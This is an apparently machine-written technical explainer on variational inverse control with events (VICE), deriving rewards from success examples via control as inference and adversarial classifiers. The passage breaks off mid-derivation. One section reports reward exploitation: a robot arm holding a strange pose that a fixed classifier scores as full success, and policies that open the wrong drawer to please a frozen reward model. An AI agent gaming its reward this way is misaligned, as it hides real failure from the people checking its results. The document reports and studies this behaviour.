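# Variational inverse control with events (VICE): learning a reward from success examples with an adversarial classifier

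## Rewards from success examples, and how a fixed classifier is exploited

Variational inverse control with events (VICE) teaches a robot or simulated agent a task from examples of the finished task. For example, a person supplies photographs of a book standing in its slot on a shelf. A classifier learns to tell those photographs from the robot's camera images, and the robot learns to act in ways that raise the classifier's score. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced the method in *Variational Inverse Control with Events* as a substitute for the reward function, the formula for success that a programmer otherwise has to write by hand.

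### Reinforcement learning in brief

VICE belongs to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each time step t the agent observes a state s_t, such as the joint angles of an arm or a camera image, and picks an action a_t, such as a set of motor torques. The world then moves to a new state by rules that the agent usually does not know. The policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The reward r(s,a) is a number that the agent receives at every step, and the return is the sum of those numbers over an episode, normally with a discount γ slightly below 1 that shrinks later rewards:

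return = Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t)

Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return. Fu and colleagues used a discount factor of γ = 0.99 when they learned rewards from data, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one.

A policy also determines the state distribution d(s), or state occupancy, which is the share of time the agent spends in each state. If an arm hovers over the table for 60 steps out of 100, the hovering states together have a share of 0.6. This distribution shifts whenever the policy changes.

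VICE uses a variant called entropy-regularised (or maximum-entropy) reinforcement learning, which adds a bonus for keeping the choice of action random. Leaving out the discount, the objective is

J(π) = E[ Σ_t ( r(s_t, a_t) − log π(a_t|s_t) ) ]

where the expectation E runs over the states and actions that the policy produces. The term −log π(a|s) is large when the agent takes an action that its policy makes unlikely, and its average is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how spread out the choices are. Many implementations multiply this term by a weight so that they can tune how much randomness to keep.

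For example, in a single choice between two actions with rewards 0 and −1, an ordinary agent always takes the first. The entropy-regularised agent does best by choosing each action with probability proportional to e^r, which gives 1/1.37 = 0.73 for the first and 0.27 for the second. Its objective is then log 1.37 = 0.31, compared with 0 for always taking the first action. Under this objective, the reward therefore sets the relative frequency of behaviours as well as their ranking.

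The distance between two such sets of probabilities has a standard measure. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a distribution p to a distribution q is the average, over samples from p, of the logarithm of their ratio:

D_KL(p‖q) = E_{x~p}[ log p(x) − log q(x) ]

The KL divergence is zero only when p and q are the same, and swapping the two generally changes its value. In the two-action example, J(π) equals 0.31 minus the KL divergence from the policy to the 73/27 split, so raising J(π) is the same as reducing that divergence. Fu and colleagues write their objective in the same form, with whole trajectories (sequences of states and actions) in place of single actions.

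### Why people supply success examples

All of this assumes that the reward is given, which is often true in simulation. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a standard walking task, where the reward adds terms for staying upright and moving forward and subtracts a penalty for effort. The simulator can compute every term. Even so, a carelessly written reward can encourage the wrong behavior. In an old textbook example that Fu and colleagues repeat, a vacuum robot rewarded for each bit of dirt it picks up can earn a high reward by dumping the dirt and picking it up again.

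A physical robot with a camera can't directly measure a reward such as "minus the distance from the mug to the coaster", because its images contain only pixels. Someone has to build a vision system that finds the mug and the coaster, even though learning directly from images was supposed to make that system unnecessary. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) gives this requirement as the main obstacle to using learning from images outside the laboratory. Researchers have avoided it with motion capture, or with thermal cameras for tracking poured liquid, but each new task then needs new instruments.

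Demonstrations are the obvious alternative. A person steers the robot through the task many times, and the agent either copies the motions or infers a reward that would explain them. The person must be able to do the task with the robot's body and must record full sequences of states and actions. A success example is much easier to provide because it is just a state or image in which the task is already done. The person can put the mug on the coaster by hand and take a picture. Singh (2019) points out in *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* that success examples also leave the agent free to find its own way of doing the task. However, a picture of the end state doesn't show how to get there, so the agent has to learn that from the reward and its own attempts.

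### What a classifier's output means

To turn success examples into a reward, the simplest plan is to train a success classifier, a model c(s) that takes a state and returns a number between 0 and 1. It needs positives (the success examples) and negatives (states labelled as not successful). Write p+(s) for how common a state is among the positives and p−(s) for how common it is among the negatives. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss:

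L(c) = − E_{s~p+}[ log c(s) ] − E_{s~p−}[ log(1 − c(s)) ]

The first term penalises low scores on positive examples, and the second penalises high scores on negative ones. The penalty is largest for confident mistakes. A positive example scored at 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, while one scored at 0.01 has a loss of 4.6.

What would a perfect learner output? Suppose that c can take any value at each state, independently of the others. Then one can treat each state separately and look for the value of c that maximises

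p+ log c + p− log(1 − c)

The derivative with respect to c is p+/c − p−/(1 − c). It is zero when p+(1 − c) = p− c, and since the expression curves downwards everywhere, that point is the maximum. Hence

c(s) = p+(s) / (p+(s) + p−(s))

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) proved this result in *Generative Adversarial Nets* for the classifier used to train their image generators, where two networks similarly compete.

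If a state makes up 6% of the positives and 2% of the negatives, the ideal classifier output is c = 0.06/(0.06 + 0.02) = 0.75. The odds, c/(1 − c), are 3, the ratio of the two frequencies, and their logarithm is log 3 ≈ 1.10. This logarithm is the log density ratio, log p+(s) − log p−(s), which appears throughout the theory of VICE.

Now leave the state and the positives alone and change only the negatives, so that the same state makes up 18% of them. The output drops to 0.25. Nothing about the state has changed, and the task is as done or as undone as before. The formula gives the probability that a state came from the pile of positives, which is a different thing from the probability that the task is done, and it depends on whatever someone chose to put in the other pile. (It depends on the sizes of the piles as well. The formula assumes equal weight for both; with five negatives for every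 positive, and no correction, the 0.75 of the first example would become 0.375.)

The formula gives 0/0 for a state that occurs in neither set of training examples. Goodfellow and colleagues note in their proof that the ideal classifier need not be defined at such states. A neural network still outputs a number there, but the training loss does not directly constrain it.

### The fixed classifier and the arm that did not push

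A fixed classifier is trained once, before the agent starts learning, and is not updated afterwards. Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a fixed classifier trained on equal numbers of success examples and negatives from a random policy. Acting at random is an easy way to collect failures, and such a classifier can score very well on test images drawn from the same two sources.

Singh published an example in which a robot was trained to push a green object onto a red marker, with the classifier's success probability as the reward. After training, the robot moved its arm into a peculiar position and the classifier gave a success probability of 1.0, the highest possible reward, even though the object was not on the marker. This is classifier exploitation, in which the agent reaches states that the classifier wrongly scores as success.

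Singh's explanation is that the classifier had never seen negatives of this kind. The odd pose is an instance of the 0/0 case. It was absent from the success images, and also from the negatives because nothing had ever put the arm there, so its high score was an accident of how the network extrapolates. Such errors would do little harm if the agent met them at random, but reinforcement learning searches for high reward and tends to find them. A classifier that errs on one test image in a thousand is 99.9% accurate, but an agent that discovers one of those errors and can hold the pose collects full reward at every step. The classifier is then wrong nearly all the time on the states this agent visits. High test accuracy on p+ and p− therefore doesn't ensure that the reward is right on d(s), where it has to be.

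One possible fix is to collect better negatives, though Singh objects that they would have to cover every part of the space the robot might visit, which a person can hardly list in advance. That may be too pessimistic for some tasks. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers before learning began, typically on 200 positives and 1,000 negatives that took about five minutes to gather, and added more examples by hand where they found false scores. Their robots reached 100% success on tasks such as inserting memory cards and fitting a timing belt. But the robots also started from 20 to 30 demonstrations for most tasks, and a person usually stood by to correct them. Both probably kept the arm near states like those in the classifier's training data. An agent with only success examples gets no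 such guidance and has to explore. Learned success classifiers are still used for industrial assembly. *PAKT* (Johannsmeier and Narang, 2026) gives a reward of 1 whenever the classifier's probability exceeds 0.85, and 0 otherwise.

Larger models have not removed the problem. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, tested frozen general-purpose reward models, which score a video of the robot against a written instruction, in this case to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Training against one such model, Robometer, raised success by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but also raised the share of failed attempts that opened the upper drawer by 10.9 points from 14.1%. The same training on the simulator's own record of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures roughly unchanged. In 120 trials per reward on a physical arm, policies trained against Robometer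 opened the wrong drawer 24.2% of the time, compared with 10.0% for those trained on true completion.

The mechanism differs a little from Singh's case. Opening the wrong drawer looks like progress rather than a freak pose, and it scores far above the fumbling that makes up most failures. A policy that shifts its behaviour in proportion to e^r will therefore open the wrong drawer more often, even if real success scores just as high. A rising success rate can hide this exploitation. In Singh's case, anyone watching could see it because the robot left its object in the wrong place.

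A fixed classifier can also become inaccurate when conditions change, even if the agent doesn't exploit it. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *EvoHIL*, changed the lighting while robots were working and found that the classifier from before the change agreed poorly with the human operator's confirmations of success. Agreement recovered when they kept updating the classifier from those confirmations.

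VICE also updates the classifier, but without asking anyone for new labels. It uses the agent's own states as negatives and alternates between training the agent on the current classifier's reward and retraining the classifier to separate the success examples from the states the agent now visits. Suppose the odd arm pose comes to fill 30% of the agent's time, while something like it makes up 0.01% of the success images. At the next round, the ideal output for that pose is 0.0001/(0.0001 + 0.3), or about 0.0003, and the reward for holding it is gone. The person therefore no longer has to guess which failures the agent will find. But once the agent begins to succeed, its successes also become negatives. By the same formula, if its states ever match the success examples exactly, the ideal classifier returns 1/2 everywhere.

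Derivations show what reward this changing classifier provides. Simulations, controlled studies of unstable training, and trials on physical robots test whether an agent can learn from that reward.

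## Theory: choosing actions by assuming that an event happens

Suppose a robot tries to shelve a book and sometimes succeeds. If we know how the world responds to its motions, we can calculate how likely each motion is to end in success. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the robot made each motion, given that the attempt succeeded. In control as inference, we assume that the desired outcome happens and choose actions using their probabilities under that assumption. Fu and colleagues built VICE on this idea, which explains why the logarithm of a probability can serve as a reward.

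### From costs to probabilities

In *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (2009), Kappen, Gómez and Opper trace the idea to linear systems with quadratic costs, where finding the best control is mathematically the same problem as estimating a hidden state from noisy measurements. Todorov found a similar link for a class of problems with discrete states in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, and developed it further in *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (2009).

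Todorov's system has passive dynamics p(s'|s), which describe how it behaves when left alone. The agent replaces these probabilities with its own, u(s'|s). The cost of each step is q(s) + D_KL(u‖p), where q(s) is the cost of being in the state and D_KL(u‖p) is the cost of changing the probabilities. In one of Todorov's examples, a fair coin has a cost of 1 if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, and the agent may bias it. The best probability of heads is 0.27, because a stronger bias would increase the divergence by more than it reduced the expected state cost. The two-action agent with rewards 0 and −1 had the same split because, in both cases, the best probabilities are the passive ones multiplied by e^(−cost) and rescaled to sum to 1.

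For longer problems, let v(s) be the lowest expected cost from state s to the end, and let z(s) = e^(−v(s)). Then

z(s) = e^(−q(s)) Σ_s' p(s'|s) z(s')

The usual equation for v requires searching for the best action at every state. This equation is linear in z, so a standard solver can handle it. Todorov used it to approximate shortest paths on a map of 190,914 internet routers. Rounding the answers down gave every path length exactly, and the method was about five times faster than dynamic programming.

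Kappen and colleagues wrote the same kind of problem in terms of whole trajectories. If p(τ) is the probability of trajectory τ under the passive dynamics, the best distribution over trajectories is

p*(τ) = p(τ) e^(−cost(τ)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with p(τ) as the prior and e^(−cost) as the likelihood of some observation. All that is missing is something to observe.

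### The event model

*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018), a tutorial that became the standard reference, adds a yes-or-no "optimality variable" at every time step. The probability of "yes" is e^r, where r is the reward. Levine concedes that this choice may look arbitrary at first. Rewards must be zero or less because a probability can't exceed 1, but subtracting the highest possible reward from every reward ensures this.

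Fu and colleagues read the equation in the other direction. They start from an event that a person could name, such as "the book is in its slot", and let p(e_t=1|s_t,a_t) be the probability that it happens at step t. The reward follows:

r(s_t, a_t) = log p(e_t=1|s_t, a_t)

An event probability of 1 gives a reward of 0, a probability of 0.5 gives −0.69, and 0.01 gives −4.6. The agent never has to observe whether the event occurred. This suits a cleaning robot, which has only its own sensors to judge whether the room is clean. We assume for now that the event probabilities are given; VICE later learns them from success examples.

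The model also includes the transition probabilities, p(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t), and a prior over actions, p0(a|s), which gives the probability of each action before any assumption about the event. Fu and colleagues make this prior uniform, which loses no generality because any other prior can be replaced by a uniform one with an adjusted reward.

One can then condition the model on different assumptions about when the event happens. An ALL query assumes that it happens at every step, as when a robot must stay balanced on a unicycle. An AT query assumes that it happens at one chosen step t*, such as the end of an episode. An ANY query assumes that it happens at least once, which fits most tasks that can be finished.

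### The ALL query, step by step

The calculation runs backwards from the last step, T. Define the backward message

β_t(s,a) = p(e_t=1, …, e_T=1 | s_t=s, a_t=a)

the probability that the event happens at every remaining step if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the prior. At the last step this is simply p(e_T=1|s,a). At any earlier step the event must happen now, and then at all later steps from whatever state comes next:

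β_t(s,a) = p(e_t=1|s,a) · E_s'[ β_{t+1}(s') ]

The message for a state alone averages over actions:

β_t(s) = Σ_a p0(a|s) β_t(s,a)

Bayes' rule now gives the probability of an action, assuming the event:

p(a | s, e_t=1, …, e_T=1) = p0(a|s) β_t(s,a) / β_t(s)

Events before time t can be left out of the condition because the current state contains everything from the past that affects the future. The resulting conditional distribution over actions is the policy. It gives an action a higher probability than the prior does when that action makes the event more likely than average.

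To see the link with reinforcement learning, take logarithms. With Q_t(s,a) = log β_t(s,a) and V_t(s) = log β_t(s),

Q_t(s,a) = log p(e_t=1|s,a) + log E_s'[ e^(V_{t+1}(s')) ]

V_t(s) = log Σ_a p0(a|s) e^(Q_t(s,a))

If each action leads to exactly one next state, the expectation disappears and the first line becomes Q_t(s,a) = r + V_{t+1}(s'), the immediate reward plus the value of the next state. V is a softened maximum of Q, as is typical of entropy-regularised learning, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning uses the highest Q.

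The objective agrees as well. In such a deterministic world, the KL divergence from the policy's trajectories to the trajectories that Bayes' rule gives is

D_KL( π(τ) ‖ p(τ|e_{1:T}=1) ) = E_π[ Σ_t ( log π(a_t|s_t) − log p0(a_t|s_t) − log p(e_t=1|s_t,a_t) ) ] + log p(e_{1:T}=1)

where e_{1:T}=1 means that the event happens at every step. The last term does not depend on the policy, and with a uniform prior the p0 terms are constant too. What remains is −J(π), the negative of the entropy-regularised objective, with log p(e_t=1|s_t,a_t) as the reward, so a smaller divergence again means a higher J(π).

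For example, the two-action agent's rewards of 0 and −1 correspond to event probabilities of 1 and 0.37. If the agent picks an action at random, the event happens with probability 0.68. Given that the event happened, the probability that the agent picked the first action is 0.5/0.68 = 0.73.

### The ANY and AT queries

For an ANY query, let β_t(s,a) be the probability that the event happens at least once from step t onwards. Either it happens now, or it fails to happen now and happens later:

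β_t(s,a) = p(e_t=1|s,a) + p(e_t=0|s,a) · E_s'[ β_{t+1}(s') ]

In logarithms this gives the ANY backup of Fu and colleagues:

Q_t(s,a) = log( p(e_t=1|s,a) + p(e_t=0|s,a) · E_s'[ e^(V_{t+1}(s')) ] )

Fu and colleagues leave the weights p0 out of the definition of V and integrate e^Q over the actions directly. This is harmless for ALL, because it adds the same constant at every step of a fixed-length episode. In the ANY backup, e^V is combined with ordinary probabilities, so the constant no longer cancels. Suppose the next state offers two actions, each leading to success with probability 0.6. The unweighted sum gives e^V = 1.2, which is not a probability and makes waiting look better than certain success now. The weighted average gives 0.6.

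An AT query uses the ALL equations with log p(e=1) as the reward at step t* and zero reward at every other step. The agent's actions after t* cannot affect whether the event happens at t*, so the policy then reverts to the prior.

The choice of query can change which action is best. Suppose an agent must commit to one of two paths, each two steps long. The event probabilities are 0.6 and 0.6 on path A, and 0.1 and 0.95 on path B. The ALL query multiplies the probabilities, so path A scores higher, with 0.36 against 0.095. The ANY query is computed backward from the last step. Path B scores 0.95 at step 2 and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.955 at step 1, which is higher than path A's 0.84.

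| Query | Path A | Path B | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALL | 0.36 | 0.095 | 79% |
| ANY | 0.84 | 0.955 | 47% |
| AT step 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 86% |
| AT step 2 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 39% |

The agent favours the steady path under ALL and the path with one very good moment under ANY. Fu and colleagues saw a similar contrast in their HalfCheetah and Lobber simulations. But under ANY the agent still takes the worse path 47% of the time, because both paths usually succeed and the policy chooses each in proportion to its probability of success. A smaller weight on the entropy term makes the agent choose the better path more often. Fu and colleagues used weights of 0.1 and 0.01 when they learned event probabilities. A weight of 0.1 raises the ratio of the two probabilities to the tenth power, so the agent takes path B 78% of the time, and with a weight of 0.01 it almost always takes path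 B. In terms of the event model, a weight of 0.1 is like assuming that ten independent draws of the event variables on the same path all succeeded.

If every event probability is 0 or 1, ANY resembles the first-exit problem, in which the agent receives a reward of 1 on reaching the goal and the episode ends. Fu and colleagues give Q = 0 where the goal is reachable and −∞ where it isn't, while the first-exit problem has values of 1 and 0, and they conclude that both yield the same policy. This is correct if the agent will choose the best action at every later step. But the messages average over the prior's actions, so their values fall in between, and a state with many routes to the goal gets a higher value than one with a single narrow route. Todorov noticed the same property in linearly solvable problems and described it as a preference for error tolerance.

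### Discounting, and acting after the event

The model so far has no discount factor. Levine adds one by changing the dynamics so that after every action, the agent has a probability of 1 − γ of entering an absorbing state, which it can never leave. With γ = 0.99, an episode lasts 100 steps on average. The event's probability in the absorbing state depends on the query. For ALL, Fu and colleagues set it to 1, so the steps after absorption add a reward of log 1 = 0. For ANY, they set it to 0, since otherwise the agent would succeed by waiting to be absorbed.

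The ANY policy's backward message at step t covers only step t and later, so the policy ignores whether the event has already happened. Once the book is in its slot, for example, the assumption "the event happens at least once" is satisfied, and under Bayes' rule the agent should return to its prior. The policy instead keeps trying to make the event happen. Fu and colleagues call it the seeking policy and point out that it is identical to the correct policy until the event happens, after which the agent's behaviour no longer affects the objective.

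They also derive the non-seeking version. It carries forward F_t, the probability that the event has happened by step t:

F_t = F_{t−1} + (1 − F_{t−1}) · p(e_t=1|s,a)

and weights each action by F_{t−1} + (1 − F_{t−1}) β_t(s,a) in place of β_t(s,a). Take two actions with messages of 0.8 and 0.2. The seeking policy always picks the first 80% of the time. If the event has already happened with probability 0.9, the weights become 0.98 and 0.92, and the non-seeking policy picks it 52% of the time. So when nobody observes the event, the two policies drift apart gradually as F grows. For most robot tasks the seeking policy is probably the better one to have anyway. A robot that has shelved the book should keep it there, and a robot that only believes it has done so should keep trying.

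### When the environment is random

This works when each action has one outcome. In a random environment, the term log E[e^V] can favor risky actions, because one good outcome dominates the expectation however bad the others are. Suppose that a risky action leads to a state with V = 0 in 10% of cases and to one with V = −100 in the rest, while a safe action always leads to V = −3. The risky action's score is log(0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × e^(−100)) ≈ −2.3, which is higher than the safe action's −3, even though the risky action's average value is −90.

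Levine explains the optimism by noting that assuming success changes the probabilities of the next state as well as those of the actions. Given that the risky action ended well, the lucky outcome almost certainly occurred, so p(s'|s,a,e=1) puts nearly all its weight there, although the true p(s'|s,a) gives it 10%. The inferred policy therefore suits an environment where the lucky outcome is nearly certain. In Todorov's formulation, the agent can actually change the next-state probabilities, subject to a KL cost. Bušić and Meyn (2018), in *Action-Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Kullback–Leibler Cost*, identify this freedom as a crucial assumption and single out the case where part of the randomness comes from nature. This is the case for a robot that can choose how to grip the book but can't change the chance that the book slips from that grip.

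The remedy is to search only among trajectory distributions that an agent could actually produce:

q(τ) = p(s_1) Π_t p(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t) π(a_t|s_t)

The starting state and the dynamics are the true ones, and only the policy π can vary. Approximating a distribution by the closest member of a restricted family is called variational inference, which is where VICE gets the first word of its name. Write E for the assumed statement, whether ALL, AT or ANY. Its log-probability under the prior satisfies

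log p(E) = log E_q[ p(τ,E) / q(τ) ] ≥ E_q[ log p(τ,E) − log q(τ) ]

The inequality is Jensen's: the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. The dynamics appear in both p(τ,E) and q(τ), so they cancel on the right. With a uniform prior this leaves, apart from a constant,

J(π) = E_π[ log p(E|τ) − Σ_t log π(a_t|s_t) ]

For ALL, log p(E|τ) is the sum of log p(e_t=1|s_t,a_t) over the trajectory, and J(π) is the entropy-regularised objective again, now valid in a random environment. The backup becomes

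Q_t(s,a) = log p(e_t=1|s,a) + E_s'[ V_{t+1}(s') ]

with the expectation outside the logarithm. The risky action now scores −90 and the safe one −3.

*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) derived the same kind of backup from a different starting point. Ziebart and his colleagues wanted to predict people's decisions in uncertain surroundings. They argued that a future state cannot influence an action taken before that state was known, so they measured the randomness of each action given only the states seen so far. They proved that the resulting predictions have the smallest worst-case log loss consistent with the data.

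For ANY the correction is less tidy. Along one trajectory,

p(E|τ) = 1 − Π_t p(e_t=0|s_t,a_t)

and Fu and colleagues compute its logarithm recursively as Q̂_t = log( p(e_t=1) + p(e_t=0) e^Q̂_{t+1} ). In a random environment one can't average this formula by inserting the average of Q̂_{t+1}, because the logarithm bends. The corrected ANY objective thus has no simple state-by-state backup like the one for ALL. Fu and colleagues instead give a policy-gradient method, which runs whole episodes, computes Q̂ for each, and makes the actions in high-scoring episodes more likely.

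### Expected log-probability and the chance of success

Even the corrected objective differs from the probability that the event happens. The probability is E_π[p(E|τ)], an average over the policy's possible trajectories, while the objective contains the average of the logarithm, E_π[log p(E|τ)], which can rank policies differently.

In a random environment, ignoring entropy, the objective can rank a policy that succeeds half the time above one that succeeds about 90% of the time. If every run of the first policy has an event probability of 0.5, its score is log 0.5 = −0.69. If luck in the environment makes success nearly certain on 90% of the second policy's runs, but the event probability is 0.0001 on the other 10%, its score is about 0.1 × log 0.0001 = −0.92, which is lower.

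The ranking also depends on small differences in event probability that hardly matter in practice. If the bad runs have an event probability of 0.001 rather than 0.0001, the second policy's success rate rises by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, but its score becomes −0.691 and it narrowly wins. When a neural network supplies the event probabilities, the ranking may depend on how close to zero they are for hopeless states.

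Discounting brings the same problem into the ANY query even when the environment is otherwise predictable, because absorption is itself a random outcome. The discounted recursion of Fu and colleagues is

Q̂_t = γ log( p(e_t=1) + p(e_t=0) e^Q̂_{t+1} ) + (1 − γ) log p(e_t=1)

For example, an agent might need 50 steps to reach a goal where success is certain, with an event probability of 0.0001 at each step on the way. With γ = 0.99, it survives to the goal with probability 0.61, which has a logarithm of −0.50. The recursion gives about −3.6 because each step adds a small chance of being cut off when success is very unlikely. If the event probability on the way were exactly zero, every path that starts away from the goal would score −∞. The discounted ANY objective therefore needs event probabilities above zero everywhere.

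Uncorrected exact inference avoids the variational version's excessive caution about rare bad runs, but it takes too much risk when the entropy term has a low weight. With a weight of 1, it ranks the two policies correctly because it takes the logarithm after averaging, which gives log 0.9 = −0.11 against −0.69. The earlier gamble is also more reasonable if only the event matters, since V = −3 means a 5% chance of success and the risky action has a 10% chance. These results hold only at that weight. With a weight of 0.01, exact inference raises event probabilities to the hundredth power, so a safe action with an event probability of 0.9 scores 0.9^100, or about 0.00003, and loses to a gamble that succeeds one time in ten.

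Before VICE, Toussaint and Storkey (2006), in *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes*, posed an inference problem whose solution does maximise the success rate. They treat the policy as an unknown parameter to fit, draw the episode length T at random with probability (1 − γ)γ^T, and place a single yes-or-no reward at the last step. The probability that this reward is a yes equals (1 − γ) times the discounted return, so the best-fitting policy also has the highest return. For the two policies above, this means comparing 0.9 with 0.5, which gives the correct choice.

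Toussaint and Storkey's method amounts to an AT query about a randomly drawn step, which differs from asking for the event to happen at least once (ANY). If steps 1 and 2 are equally likely to be drawn, path A scores 0.6 and path B 0.525, the reverse of the ANY ranking. To get the ANY behaviour, the episode has to end at the first success. Their method also takes more computation because it repeatedly works out which trajectories probably led to the reward and then updates the policy, whereas Kappen and colleagues point out that their own formulation finds the best control in one backward pass.

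Dvijotham and Todorov's *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* also gives a family of solvable problems with an explicit parameter for attitude to risk, where larger positive values make the agent more risk-averse. VICE has no such parameter and keeps the logarithm. The logarithm helps an agent learn while it is still failing almost every time, because raising the event probability from 0.0001 to 0.001 increases the reward by 2.3, even though the success rate barely changes.

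### What the agent does not yet know

The best-known criticism of control as inference concerns exploration. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) argues that the framework ignores epistemic uncertainty, the agent's ignorance about how its world works. The backups treat the dynamics and rewards as known, but a learning agent has only estimates of them, and it should sometimes take an action because it knows little about that action.

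In their simplest example, an agent repeatedly chooses among N actions. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives either +2 every time or −2 every time, with equal probability, and the agent doesn't know which. The other actions give slightly less than 1. The agent should try action 2 once, because it risks only a single loss to learn something it can use in every later choice. Control as inference uses only the average reward of action 2, which is zero, and so gives it a weight of e^0 = 1, against about e^1 = 2.7 for each of the others. With 100 actions, the agent tries action 2 on about 0.4% of its turns, although there is a 50% chance that it is the best.

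O'Donoghue and colleagues measured the average total loss relative to an agent that knows the answer from the start. The ideal strategy loses 1.5. Thompson sampling, which draws one possible world at random from the agent's beliefs and acts as if it were true, loses 2. The loss of soft Q-learning, a standard algorithm derived from control as inference, grows at least in proportion to N.

This problem gets worse in longer tasks. In *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*, Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023) analyse a chain of L states with a reward of either +1 or −1 at the far end. Each step carries a small negative reward, and the agent can leave at any point. Soft Q-learning leaves with probability one half at every state, so it needs on the order of 2^L episodes to reach the end, or about a million for a chain of 20. Thompson sampling needs two on average,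 because it acts on a single guess about the final reward for the whole episode.

The same paper shows that an agent with correct probabilities can also fail if it samples each action independently. At each state, moving right has a 50% chance of being the best action, so such an agent also needs about 2^L episodes. But an agent that has already taken one step to the right has acted on the belief that the end gives a reward of +1, and under that belief it should continue to the end. Tarbouriech and colleagues therefore condition each action on the earlier ones having been optimal, which reduces the expected number of episodes to two. Computing those probabilities is intractable in most problems, so they also derive an approximation, VAPOR, which goes straight to the end of this chain.

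The main published answers to the criticism are two repairs, K-learning and the later VAPOR, and O'Donoghue worked on both. K-learning keeps the soft backup but adds a reward bonus for each action, which shrinks as the agent tries that action more often. It also adjusts the amount of randomness on a schedule. In the problem with one unknown action, its loss stays below about 2.2.

O'Donoghue and colleagues also concede that algorithms from control as inference can perform extremely well where exploration isn't the bottleneck, and that they are often easy to combine with neural networks. They also accept using the probabilities as a mathematical device for deriving algorithms, as long as nobody mistakes them for the agent's real beliefs about which action is best.

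Part of the criticism does not apply to VICE, because the variable e_t stands for a concrete event, such as a book being in its slot, rather than for whether an action is optimal. The point about exploration does apply, because a VICE agent starts without knowing the dynamics and its success examples do not show how to reach the goal. The entropy term keeps the agent's actions varied but gives no bonus for trying what it knows least about. If the arm must make 20 correct moves in a row before its first useful contact with the book, random variation will rarely produce them unless the event probability already rises along the way.

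## Theory: from success examples to alternating classifier and policy updates

The event model takes p(e=1|s,a) as given. Fu and colleagues estimate it from success examples by maximum likelihood, choosing the event probabilities that make those examples most likely.

### The likelihood of the success examples

Suppose a reference policy runs for a long time and produces state s with action a at frequency p(s,a). Now keep only the moments at which the event happened. By Bayes' rule, the frequency of (s,a) among those moments is

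p(s,a|e=1) = p(e=1|s,a) p(s,a) / p(e=1)

Fu and colleagues assume that the success examples come from this distribution. In place of the unknown event probability they put a neural network p_θ(e=1|s,a) with weights θ. The denominator then becomes the normalising constant

Z_θ = Σ_{s,a} p_θ(e=1|s,a) p(s,a)

which is the model's overall probability of the event. Write f_θ(s,a) for log p_θ(e=1|s,a). Since p(s,a) does not depend on θ, the average log-likelihood of the examples is, apart from a constant,

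L(θ) = E_data[ f_θ(s,a) ] − log Z_θ

The first term alone would be useless, because a network that outputs 1 everywhere maximises it. The second term favours a low event probability overall, so the best solution gives high probabilities near the examples and low ones elsewhere.

The examples don't determine the overall level of the event probabilities. Halving every probability lowers both terms of L(θ) by log 2, so the likelihood stays the same. For ALL and AT queries this is harmless because it only adds a constant to the reward, but for ANY queries it can change the decision. In the earlier example, path A had event probabilities of 0.6 and 0.6, giving a 0.84 chance of at least one event, while path B had 0.1 and 0.95, giving 0.955. After halving, path A ranks above path B, with 0.510 against 0.501.

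To train the network we need the gradient of L. The first term gives E_data[∇f_θ]. For the second, use the identity ∇p = p ∇log p:

∇log Z_θ = Σ_{s,a} [ p_θ(e=1|s,a) p(s,a) / Z_θ ] ∇f_θ(s,a)

The bracket is p_θ(s,a|e=1), the model's own distribution of successful states and actions. Hence

∇L(θ) = E_data[ ∇f_θ ] − E_{p_θ(s,a|e=1)}[ ∇f_θ ]

If f had a separate adjustable value for every state-action pair, the gradient for each pair would be its share of the success examples minus its share under the model, and learning would stop when the two shares were equal for every pair. For example, if a pair with the book in the slot made up 90% of the examples and 20% of the model's distribution, its gradient would be 0.7, so its event probability would rise.

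The first expectation is easy to estimate because we already have the examples. The second is hard because of the normalising constant, Z. Calculating it exactly would mean summing over every possible image, and there are more than 10^29,000 colour images of even 64 by 64 pixels. We could instead run the reference policy and average over the states it visits, but this would usually miss the states that matter most for Z. If random motion puts the book in its slot on one step in a million, a batch of 10,000 steps will contain no such state 99% of the time.

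Fu and colleagues therefore train a policy to produce the samples. Sampling from p_θ(s,a|e=1) means behaving as if the event happens, which is the control problem of the previous section with f_θ as the reward. The current event probabilities define a reward, the policy learns from it, and the policy's states and actions are used to estimate the second expectation and improve the event probabilities, after which the cycle repeats. Fu and colleagues liken this to expectation–maximisation, a standard statistical method that alternates between filling in missing data and refitting a model.

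### A classifier with the same gradient

VICE trains a classifier instead of putting the policy's samples directly into the gradient. Fu and colleagues adapted the classifier's form from *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017). *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) had earlier proved the underlying result for whole trajectories.

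Let x be a trajectory, p_θ(x) its probability under the model and q(x) its probability under the current policy. The ideal classifier between examples and policy samples outputs p+(x)/(p+(x) + q(x)). Finn and colleagues build q into the classifier and leave only the other part to be learned:

D_θ(x) = p_θ(x) / (p_θ(x) + q(x))

Its log-odds are

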